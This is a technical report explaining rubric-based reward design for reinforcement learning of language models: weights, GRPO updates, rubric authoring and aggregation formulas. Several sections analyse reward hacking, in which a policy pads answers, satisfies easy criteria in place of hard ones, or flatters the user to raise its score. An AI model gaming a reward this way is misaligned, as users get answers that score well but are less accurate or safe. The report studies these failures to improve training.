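# Rubric design for reinforcement learning from AI feedback on open-ended tasks

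## What a rubric reward is

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single right answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number for it, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In the rubric-based version, a second AI model sets the reward by checking the output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the broader term for training in which an AI, rather than a person, judges the outputs.

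Mathematics and programming tasks don't need a rubric, because a short program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against tests, and return 1 or 0. Researchers call training on this score reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, credit it with rapid advances in both fields. An essay or an explanation of a diagnosis has no comparable answer key or set of tests. A good medical answer has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common.

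Developers already had two ways around this. They could train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, or ask a language model to grade each response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need many human comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Liu, Jin and colleagues write in *The Rules of the Game*, a survey from May 2026, that asking a model for a grade without further guidance can give unstable or biased results. A rubric, a term borrowed from educational assessment, breaks the grade into separate criteria that anyone can read. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the automatic check used in mathematics is a special case, a rubric with one criterion, "matches the correct answer", and a weight of 1.

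### Criteria and weights

The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *starting model* is the same model before this training. The *rubric* is the list of criteria for a given prompt. Each criterion has a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts for or against a response. The *judge* is the AI model that decides whether a response meets a criterion, called a "verifier" or "grader" in many papers.

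HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, includes a test prompt from a parent who writes, "My baby has a fever." *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the prompt's two physician-written criteria, each worth 5 points. The first calls for a response that recommends care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in a long text. The second calls for a response that either asks for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency or gives guidance for each likely case. The rubric below is a simpler, made-up example that shows the mechanics and isn't medical guidance.

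| | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | +5 |
| B | Asks the baby's age | +3 |
| C | Mentions fluids | +1 |
| D | Explains how to take a temperature | +1 |
| E | Recommends aspirin | −5 |

A, B, C and D are *presence criteria*, which reward the response for containing something it should. E is an *avoidance criterion*, which describes something the response should leave out. It could equally be written as "does not recommend aspirin" with a weight of +5.

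A sixth line could read "does not mention urgent care", with a weight of −5. It would have a minus sign like E but work like A, because a response could avoid the deduction by adding a sentence about urgent care. This is an *omission penalty*, a negative-weight criterion that applies when a wanted feature is missing. Real rubrics contain omission penalties. In a medical rubric that Gunjal and colleagues published, on the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severe acidosis, six of the seven items have positive weights. The seventh, labeled "pitfall" and weighted −1, begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Counting minus signs to measure how much a rubric discourages would wrongly include this item.

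A criterion's wording must also match the sign of its weight. A chemistry rubric from the same work includes a pitfall that begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume", again with a weight of −1. Taken literally, this criterion is met by an answer that avoids the assumption, so that answer loses a point. In their training runs with summed weights, Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by wording pitfalls as things done right ("avoids misinformation") and giving them a positive weight of 0.9.

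Several papers divide criteria into "presence-based" and "absence-based". An absence-based criterion checks that the answer avoids a fault, though the name could easily be read as a penalty for leaving something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a large classification of rubric items and applies it to two kinds. Some are constraints, such as not fabricating eligibility criteria. Others check that the answer contains no incorrect statements, which requires the judge to work out for itself what is true.

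### One training step

In each training step, the policy writes several different responses to the same prompt, which is possible because a language model picks each word partly at random. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt, as did Ryu and colleagues; the runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 8. The policy does not see the rubric and learns about its criteria only through the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' set-up, for example, the judge receives the criteria, but the policy receives only the user's message.

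The judge then reads each response and marks every criterion as met or not met. For a prompt with 16 responses and a 25-item rubric, that makes 400 verdicts. Under the grading instructions of Mahmoud and colleagues, a response meets a criterion with several parts only if it satisfies all of them, but it need not include every example introduced by "such as". Under the same instructions, "met" on a negative-weight criterion means that the response has the fault described, so a concise response gets "not met" on "Is overly verbose". The judge reports only whether the response fits the criterion, and the sign of the weight determines whether "met" raises or lowers the score.

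Next, the verdicts have to become one number. Write $s_i(x,y)=1$ if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $i$, and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight. When all the weights are positive, the usual reward is the weighted average

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A rubric's *coverage* is the weighted share of its criteria that a response meets. It runs from 0 to 1, so scores for prompts with long and short rubrics are on the same scale.

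Negative weights need a small repair, since they would shrink the denominator. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a common version:

$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

The denominator is now the sum of the positive weights, which is 10 in the fever rubric, and "clip" replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give the response credit for each fault it avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which is 15 in the example. A response that meets A and B and leaves out aspirin scores 8/10 by the clipped formula and 13/15 by theirs. Apart from the effect of clipping, both formulas produce the same update, because the update depends only on how the responses to one prompt compare with each other.

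The update is usually *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. It converts each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the response did than the others in its group. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $j$ is

$$\hat A_j=\frac{r_j-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

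the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here is a group of four responses to the feverish baby's parent, with the clipped formula for the reward:

| Response | Criteria met | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about babies under three months, asks the age | A, B | 8 | 0.8 | +1.4 |
| Covers everything wanted, and recommends aspirin | A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
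| Asks the age, mentions fluids | B, C | 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | D | 1 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.25. GRPO updates the policy to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It also caps how much one update can raise the probability of any word.

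The response in the second row recommends aspirin, but training still makes it slightly more likely because the other two responses were worse. In a stronger group, the same response would have had a negative advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives this dependence on the rest of the group as the reason people often run GRPO with many samples per prompt. GRPO with a single reward per response also assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, so the sentence about aspirin is reinforced as much as the sentence about urgent care. GRPO relies on many groups to distinguish the two sentences, since responses with the aspirin sentence should fall below the mean more often than otherwise similar responses without it.

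Dividing by the standard deviation also turns slight differences in reward into large advantages when all the responses to a prompt score nearly the same, because the standard deviation is then small. If they all score exactly the same, every reward equals the mean, and the prompt provides no training signal. A rubric is therefore useful for training only to the extent that it gives different scores to the responses the policy actually writes.

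GRPO is attractive largely because it takes less compute than its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The original version also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself. In rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues kept a small KL penalty, while the main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had none.

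### Explicit and implicit aggregation

*Aggregation* is the rule that turns the judge's verdicts into one reward. Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted average *explicit aggregation*. The judge may read all the criteria at once, but it returns a separate verdict on each, and ordinary arithmetic, not the judge, combines them. This report also uses the term *additive* aggregation for the weighted sum.

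In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the entire rubric, then returns a single score. Gunjal and colleagues had the judge give a rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each criterion was labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall, and the judge decided what those labels should mean in each case. For explicit aggregation, they had to set the weights themselves, and they chose 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

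Under explicit aggregation, the response that recommends aspirin scores 0.5, whatever the judge thinks of giving aspirin to a baby, because the weights are fixed in advance. Under implicit aggregation, the judge could give it a 2 out of 10 if it decides that the recommendation ruins the answer, or an 8 if it is impressed by the thoroughness. A developer who dislikes an explicit reward can trace it to particular verdicts and change the criterion responsible. An implicit reward doesn't require anyone to tune weights, but the weighing happens inside the judge, where it is harder to inspect.

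### How the method arose

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, was the forerunner of rubric rewards. The researchers wrote around ten principles for harmless behavior and had a model choose the better of two responses according to one of them. They then trained a preference model on those choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, to supply the reward. The same principles served for every prompt. Criteria written for individual prompts first became common in testing. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes a slow transition, with no single paper behind it, as the instructions given to AI judges grew more detailed. The best-known result is HealthBench (2025), which has 5,000 medical conversations and some 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. That same year, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of this kind as the reward in training.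 Their medical collection has about 20,000 prompts, each with its own rubric, written by GPT-4o, of seven or eight criteria on average.

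## How criteria are written

A person could write the five-line fever rubric in a few minutes, but training on 20,000 prompts takes 20,000 rubrics. Developers therefore have to decide who writes them and what information the writer is given. Physicians and other experts can draw on their own knowledge. A language model is far cheaper, but the quality of its criteria depends on whether it is given only the prompt or also a trusted answer or some sample responses.

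### Expert authors

HealthBench uses criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with HealthBench. Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as one on referring emergencies, recur across the benchmark. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used part of HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written summaries of medical searches. In that part, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria belonged to only one conversation.

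To save expert time, some teams have a model write the first draft. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations in China, a model drafts a rubric from the physician's original reply, physicians point out missing criteria, wrong weights or overlooked risks, and an AI agent revises the draft until the physicians have no more comments. The revisions also remove or loosen criteria that fit the original reply too closely, since another good answer would fail them. Reviewing drafts is still slow. The rubrics for *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, took about 150 hours of human work, even though Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had written the drafts.

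*RUBAS* (2026), on training AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics from three models with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the human-revised rubric was generally stricter, which suggests that people mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague. *LH-Bench* (2026) replaced eight model-written criteria with four expert-written ones that had observable boundaries, such as whether one file existed before another. Agreement between judges rose by 0.15 on kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The gain can't be credited to the experts alone, because the number of criteria and the wording changed along with the authorship. Judges can also agree and still be wrong, a warning that *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) repeats from earlier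 research.

### A model with a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric. It should be based on expert knowledge or a good substitute, such as a reference answer. It should cover several aspects of quality, including accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and include pitfall criteria for frequent or dangerous errors. It should give facts more weight than style. A judge should be able to assess each criterion separately, without outside knowledge.

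In Gunjal and colleagues' method, a model receives a question with its reference answer and writes 7 to 20 rubric items. Each item has a short title, a weight and a one-sentence description that starts with one of four labels. "Essential" items (weight 5) cover facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid. "Important" items (3 or 4) cover key reasoning and completeness, and "Optional" items (1 or 2) cover style and extra depth. "Pitfall" items (−1 or −2) cover common mistakes or omissions. Pitfalls have little weight on this scale, but the fixed values that Gunjal and colleagues used for explicit aggregation give them almost as much weight as essential items.

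A rubric written from a reference answer includes that answer's judgments. The reference answer to the bicarbonate question recommends a dose of about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and an essential criterion requires that recommendation. A response that recommended a different dose would fail the criterion, even if a specialist found the dose defensible. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) guards against this by telling the rubric-writing model to verify the reference answer's conclusions first and, where a claim is debatable, to write criteria that test the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

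A reference answer can also contain too little to base a rubric on. One chemistry question in Gunjal and colleagues' collection is about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and about the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers. The reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. The rubric has seven items, including one worth 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" modify solubility. Only the item about ethanol comes from the reference, so the model had to write the other six from the question and its own knowledge.

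Gunjal and colleagues also measured how much a reference answer helps. They set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing, a subset they call HealthBench-1k, and used about 3,500 others to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With rubrics that a model had written from reference answers, the policy scored 35.9% on the test. With the physicians' own rubrics it scored 34.8%, and with rubrics that a model had written without reference answers, 32.0%. In all three runs the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. Two more runs had no rubric at all, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference:

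| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top row, the judge compared the response with the reference answer directly. In the bottom row, only the rubric's author saw the reference answer. A rubric and a reference answer each add about eight points alone, and together they add twelve. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric run "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. They give one score per method, without error margins, so the 1.1-point difference between model-written and physician-written rubrics is not evidence that models write better ones, and they call the two comparable. The result is still surprising because the test used physicians' criteria, yet training on physician-written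 criteria gave no advantage.

Which model writes the rubrics matters somewhat less. In similar runs without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from Qwen-7B, a far weaker model, led to 31.9%.

### Several models, then merging and hardening

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used the longest pipeline to build *RubricHub*, a collection of rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. In the first of the pipeline's three stages, a model writes criteria from the prompt, a reference response and 13 principles of good rubric design. The reference response helps prevent what Li and colleagues call rubric drift, in which criteria written from a prompt alone become generic or stop matching what responses contain.

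Next, several models, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write rubrics for the same prompt, so that together they cover what any single model might miss. A model then merges the rubrics. It is instructed to combine two criteria only if their meaning is identical, and to keep the higher weight. "Verify code compiles" and "Verify code compiles without warnings" therefore stay separate, and code that compiles without warnings earns credit for both. One of the 13 principles limits a rubric to 25 criteria, but rubrics for medical and writing prompts ended up with more than 30 on average.

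In the last stage, a model compares two responses that both scored well and writes stricter criteria that, ideally, the better response passes and the other fails. For example, "Is the code correct?" might lead to a check that the code handles an edge case in linear time. The rubric keeps the earlier criteria as well.

Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from each point in the pipeline and tested it on HealthBench and a second medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med:

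| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, written directly | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With merging across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage improved scores on both tests. But HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so the gains there mainly indicate that policies trained on detailed checklists do better on other detailed checklists.

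### Criteria from sample responses

A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone has to guess how the responses will go wrong. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a directly generated rubric checks only whether a response names the right capital, so a response that names it but makes another factual error receives full reward.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written with and without sample responses. On JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the better response in each of 350 pairs, GPT-4o got 55.6% right with no rubric and 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, which is worse than guessing. With rubrics written after seeing sample responses, it got 66.8%. But on a larger collection of human preferences, GPT-4o got 64.7% with this last kind of rubric and 67.1% with none. When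 Llama 3.1 405B was the judge, it did slightly worse with these rubrics than with no rubric on both collections.

Shen and colleagues refine rubrics by repeatedly splitting and filtering criteria. A model proposes criteria after reading eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model treats it as too broad and splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards criteria that duplicate others or that favor a weak model's output over a strong model's. It stops after rejecting more than a set number of proposals, 15 in their experiments. Rubrics grew from about 7 criteria to about 20. The best version, which also gave less weight to correlated criteria, reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and beat the rubric-free judge in all four combinations of judge and test.

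Prompt-only rubrics are still practical because they need no reference answers and developers can finalize them before training starts. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write such rubrics and combined them with an overall quality rating and small programs that check limits such as length. The combination raised one judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward quality, from 66.3% to 78.1%. This suggests that prompt-only criteria can be part of a good reward, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from them rather than from the rating and the programs.

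Criteria can also come from gathered evidence or from comparisons between responses. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agent gathers evidence, and the criteria are based on what it finds. *QUBRIC* (2026) has a model compare a stronger response from a teacher model with a weaker one from the policy. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) draws new criteria from pairs of responses during training.

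### Rules for a single criterion

Nearly all the drafting instructions across these routes limit a criterion to one requirement, a property that *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) and others call "atomic". The judge returns one verdict per criterion, so a compound criterion doesn't show which part failed. For example, a RubricHub rubric for a patient whose foot reddens after ankle surgery has a 5-point item for offering safe self-care measures "without suggesting risky treatments". A response with no self-care advice loses the same five points as a response with dangerous advice.

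A criterion should also contain the facts that the judge needs. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* gives a weak criterion and its replacement, for a question about a patient's kidney test:

| Weak | Better |
|---|---|
| mentions the creatinine value | The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL |

A response that gives creatinine as 9.0 meets the weak version of the criterion because it mentions a value. That response fails the better version, which a judge can apply without access to the patient's record.

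A criterion should make clear what counts as a pass, or different judges will apply different thresholds. The handbook for the six experts who wrote rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026) required each criterion to be a single, independently verifiable assertion with an explicit condition for passing. Li and colleagues ban words such as "good" and "appropriate". This rule is hard to follow. One of the sample criteria in their own instructions, "Answer is concise and clear, without redundant explanations or off-topic content", contains four requirements, none of which has an obvious threshold.

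Most writers also want criteria specific to the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that human-written criteria for the individual query were better at telling good responses from bad. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead declares any criterion invalid if it contains names, numbers or facts from the topic. A general criterion such as "Contains no factual errors" applies to every sentence but requires the judge to know the facts, while a specific one such as "Cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" supplies the fact but leaves every other claim unchecked.

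Finally, a criterion has to distinguish between the policy's responses, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) tells the criteria-writing model that a criterion is useful only if the judge would reach different verdicts on failing and succeeding runs. It also returns criteria that applied to nearly every run so that the model can sharpen them.

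A criterion can separate responses and still be pointless. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, describe a question whose correct answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, and a wrong answer in the right style outscores a plain "Canberra". Their remedy is to test each proposed criterion twice:

1. A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. A second model picks the better version.
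2. The first model writes the best response it can that ignores the criterion, then edits it to comply. The second model again picks the better version.

A proposed criterion can be tested by removing the feature it requires from a response that has it, and adding that feature to a response that lacks it. The criterion is kept only if the version with the feature is preferred in both comparisons. For example, suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is "Check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps." Removing the steps from a response that has them leaves only an answer, so the version with the steps wins the first comparison. But another response might say in a single step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a second step does not improve that response, so the criterion is rejected.

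Such a test may be necessary because reading a rubric is a poor way to judge it. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, then asked two other models to pick the better rubric in each pair. On HealthBench, the two models chose correctly 40% and 15% of the time from the text of the rubrics, and 91% and 76% of the time when they compared responses written to satisfy each rubric.

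*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* abandons the rule that each criterion should be atomic. It replaces lists of "mentions X" items with two to five paragraphs, each describing what a good answer achieves on one dimension and what would make an answer fail.

### How avoidance gets drafted

Gunjal and colleagues instruct the model that writes medical rubrics to begin every pitfall with either "Recommends", which makes it an avoidance criterion, or "Does not mention", which makes it an omission penalty. The two sample pitfalls in the instructions, one for medicine and one for science, both begin "Does not mention". A model that imitates them will write pitfalls that call for longer answers.

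Li and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for penalties, with weights from −1 to −10. Some of the faults it lists are things a response should not contain, such as unsafe instructions or text in the wrong format, but more are omissions: missing cautions or structure, too little detail, and no request for clarification. Li and colleagues left penalties out of their final reward after trial runs that included them scored lower.

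Pitfall criteria are hard to write partly because a reference answer contains what a good response should include but doesn't list the mistakes that other responses will make. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing effective pitfalls requires anticipating a model's most common or critical failures, which often takes human expertise. Sample responses contain real mistakes, but the drafting instructions can still turn these into presence criteria. *QUBRIC* tells the model to identify flaws in the weaker response and then write criteria "capturing correct behavior". If the weaker response recommends aspirin for a baby, the resulting criterion could be "names a medicine suitable for babies", and a response that names such a medicine but also recommends aspirin would meet it. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* avoids this for safety-critical decisions by requiring one item that checks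 that a dangerous recommendation is absent.

Shen and colleagues allow only positive weights, on the ground that any negative criterion can become a positive one through rewording. That is true in logic, but in practice someone has to change the wording and the sign together, and the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published show how easily the two come apart. The boric acid rubric contains the "must not" pitfall described earlier, with its weight of −1. The paper's footnote says that pitfalls are phrased positively, and the runs with summed weights counted them at +0.9. If a judge takes the published wording literally, that change of sign corrects the boric acid item and breaks the bicarbonate one:

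| Published pitfall | Effect at −1 | Effect at +0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate: "Does not mention the risks…" | Penalizes leaving out the warning | Rewards leaving out the warning |
| Boric acid: "must not incorrectly assume…" | Penalizes avoiding the mistake | Rewards avoiding the mistake |

Some published pitfalls describe a mistake and others describe avoiding one, so no single sign works for all their weights, and anyone who trains on these rubrics with a weighted sum has to check the pitfalls one by one. This is less of a problem with implicit aggregation, because the judge is given the label "Pitfall" and can infer what the writer meant. But Gunjal and colleagues tell the judge that a response satisfying all the rubrics should score higher, which is backwards for a pitfall like "Does not mention the risks".

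### What laboratories say about their own rubrics

Weng and colleagues cite technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training now uses rubric-guided rewards. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has gone further and published some of its criteria. It used rubrics in two ways for its 2025 model, Kimi K2. One was to select training data. According to Kimi's website, every synthetic task for training the model to use tools came with a rubric, and a judge checked simulated runs against it to keep the good ones.

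The other use was in reinforcement learning on open-ended prompts, where K2 itself compared pairs of responses using several sets of criteria. A core set, covering clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, expressed the company's general values. Moonshot's staff wrote further criteria for particular kinds of instruction. A third set, meant to prevent reward hacking, consisted of avoidance criteria that a judge can check from the text alone: a response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response.

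Moonshot's prohibitions also cover disclaimers and hedges such as "this may not be accurate", and its core criteria favor a single, clear answer. The company warned that the model may therefore sometimes sound more certain than it should.

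## What the arithmetic of a rubric rewards

A rubric author can often word the same requirement as either a reward or a penalty. Whether this choice affects what a policy learns depends partly on the reward formula and the GRPO update. Together they determine which changes to a response raise its advantage, and anyone can work out these changes before training. The derivations below assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, and they do not cover how quickly a policy finds the changes that raise advantage.

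### Plus signs and minus signs

Take a criterion of weight $w$ about some wanted feature, and let $s=1$ if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A presence criterion adds $ws$ to the response's total. An omission penalty adds

$$-w(1-s)=ws-w,$$

which is the same amount minus a constant. Every response to the prompt has that constant in its total, so the group's mean has it too, and it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. In a plain sum, "+5 if the answer mentions urgent care" and "−5 if it doesn't" therefore give identical advantages. The same holds for "−5 for recommending aspirin" and "+5 for not recommending it".

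Rewriting criterion A of the fever rubric as an omission penalty also reduces the denominator, the total positive weight, from 10 to 5. This doubles every difference between the responses' scores. It also doubles their standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, so the advantages stay the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues scored 11 saved versions of a policy on HealthBench, once with HealthBench's own formula and once with a formula that turns every penalty into credit for avoiding the fault. Scores rose from 0.212 for the starting model to 0.308 for the final policy under HealthBench's formula, and from 0.474 to 0.539 under the other. The second formula gave the same responses higher scores and showed a smaller improvement, but both formulas ranked the 11 versions in the same order.

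The equivalence depends on the judge giving opposite verdicts to the two wordings. This is harder than it sounds with a criterion such as "fails to give the user accurate information", an example from Mahmoud and colleagues' grading instructions.

It also depends on the weight staying the same when the sign changes. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts criteria for mathematics problems into suggestions, pitfalls and bonuses. Each type has a fixed total weight, 0.8 for suggestions and −1.0 for pitfalls, split equally among its items. Suppose a rubric has eight suggestions, worth 0.1 each, and two pitfalls, worth −0.5 each. Rewriting the suggestion "states the formula" as the pitfall "omits the formula" would more than triple the size of that item's weight, from 0.1 to −0.33, and shrink the weight of each existing pitfall from −0.5 to −0.33.

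### Where clipping breaks the equivalence

The clipped formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which turns negative rewards into 0, is an exception. Four answers to the parent of the feverish baby show why. The right-hand columns give their rewards after criterion A becomes "does not mention urgent care", with a weight of −5.

| Answer | Criteria met | Original rubric | A as omission penalty, before clipping | After clipping |
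|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: gives only the urgent-care warning | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Y: asks the age, mentions fluids, explains the thermometer | B, C, D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Z: covers everything wanted, and recommends aspirin | A, B, C, D, E | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| W: contains nothing on the list | none | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Before clipping, both rubrics score X, Y and Z equally and put W, the empty answer, last. The advantages under both are +0.58 for X, Y and Z and −1.73 for W. Clipping then raises W's reward from −1 to 0. All four rewards are now equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group, even though W is plainly worse than X.

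Only the lower limit matters here, since a response can't earn more than the total positive weight. Once a response's penalties equal its credits, its score is 0 and further faults don't lower it. Under the original rubric, an answer that recommends aspirin and does nothing else would score −0.5 before clipping and 0 after, the same as W. The lower limit also restricts the effect of heavier penalties. Changing the weight on aspirin from −5 to −10 lowers Z's score from 0.5 to 0, but changing it to −50 has no further effect on Z.

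The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use for training avoids this problem. It gives the four answers rewards of 10/15, 10/15, 10/15 and 5/15, whichever way the author words criterion A. The problem also can't arise when every weight is positive, as in the two collections that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on, but it can with HealthBench-style rubrics, which mix positive and negative weights.

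### Compensation between criteria

Even without clipping, the tie between X, Y and Z is awkward. X includes the information that could matter most to a parent, Y is pleasant but leaves it out, and Z includes it along with advice that could harm the baby. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a weighted sum can give different patterns of verdicts the same total, and GRPO then treats the responses alike. Here GRPO makes all three answers more likely by the same amount.

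The tie comes from what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation: a response that misses an important criterion can earn the points back on easier ones. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$. When all weights are positive, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Raising $p_i$ by one percentage point always increases the reward in proportion to the criterion's share of the total weight, no matter how hard the improvement was or whether the response meets any other criterion. The paper's example compares a correct decision on how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to drink fluids. If the two have equal weights, they earn equal rewards. But the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't do reliably, while the reminder is very easy to add, so the best targets for the policy are the criteria that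 are easiest to meet.

Weights only partly correct for this, because rubric writers set them by importance, not difficulty. In the fever rubric, the urgent-care warning is worth five times as many points as mentioning fluids. If the warning is also ten times as hard to get right, mentioning fluids still earns more points for the same effort.

The paper acknowledges that this argument concerns the objective and doesn't prove where the optimizer will end up. Another reason for caution is that the highest possible score in the fever rubric still goes to an answer that meets A to D and leaves out aspirin, so a policy that can produce such an answer would score lower with Y. Compensation matters while the policy can't meet some of the criteria, or can barely meet them.

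This argument can be tested without training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again with rubrics of this kind. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it (1.1), so an answer with both edits would still have scored higher than the original.

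Compensation also has a benefit. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) presents it as partial credit, since a response can score higher by meeting one more criterion without meeting them all. A rule that rewarded only perfect answers would give X, Y, Z and W a reward of 0 each. Training experiments have also tested rules between these two extremes, such as grouping criteria or letting one failure veto the rest.

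### When it pays to add a sentence

The reward formulas do not penalize length. Ryu and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of *recall*. Its counterpart, *precision*, is the share of the response's sentences that are both needed and correct. Repetition, padding and errors don't lower a coverage reward unless some criterion covers them, so the reward encourages adding any sentence that might raise the score.

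A small model gives an idea of how favorable the bet is. Suppose the policy adds one sentence to a response. Let $a$ be the probability that the sentence newly meets any given presence criterion, and $b$ the probability that it newly breaks any given avoidance criterion. With 90.2% of the weight on presence criteria and 8.6% on avoidance criteria, the shares that Mahmoud and colleagues measured in RubricHub, the expected change in reward is

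$$\Delta R = 0.902\,a-0.086\,b.$$

This is positive until $b$ is about 10.5 times $a$. For example, if the sentence has a 2% chance of meeting each presence criterion, leaving it out is better only when its chance of breaking each avoidance criterion is above about 21%. With HealthBench's shares, 76.1% and 22.5%, the break-even ratio is 3.4.

The model is illustrative, and the ratio depends on its assumptions. It treats all presence criteria as equally likely targets and all avoidance criteria as equally likely to be broken. It also assumes that no presence criterion is met yet, that no avoidance criterion is broken yet, and that the reward is a plain sum without clipping or a length penalty. Some training runs do penalize length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, responses longer than 4,096 tokens lost up to 0.5 of their reward.

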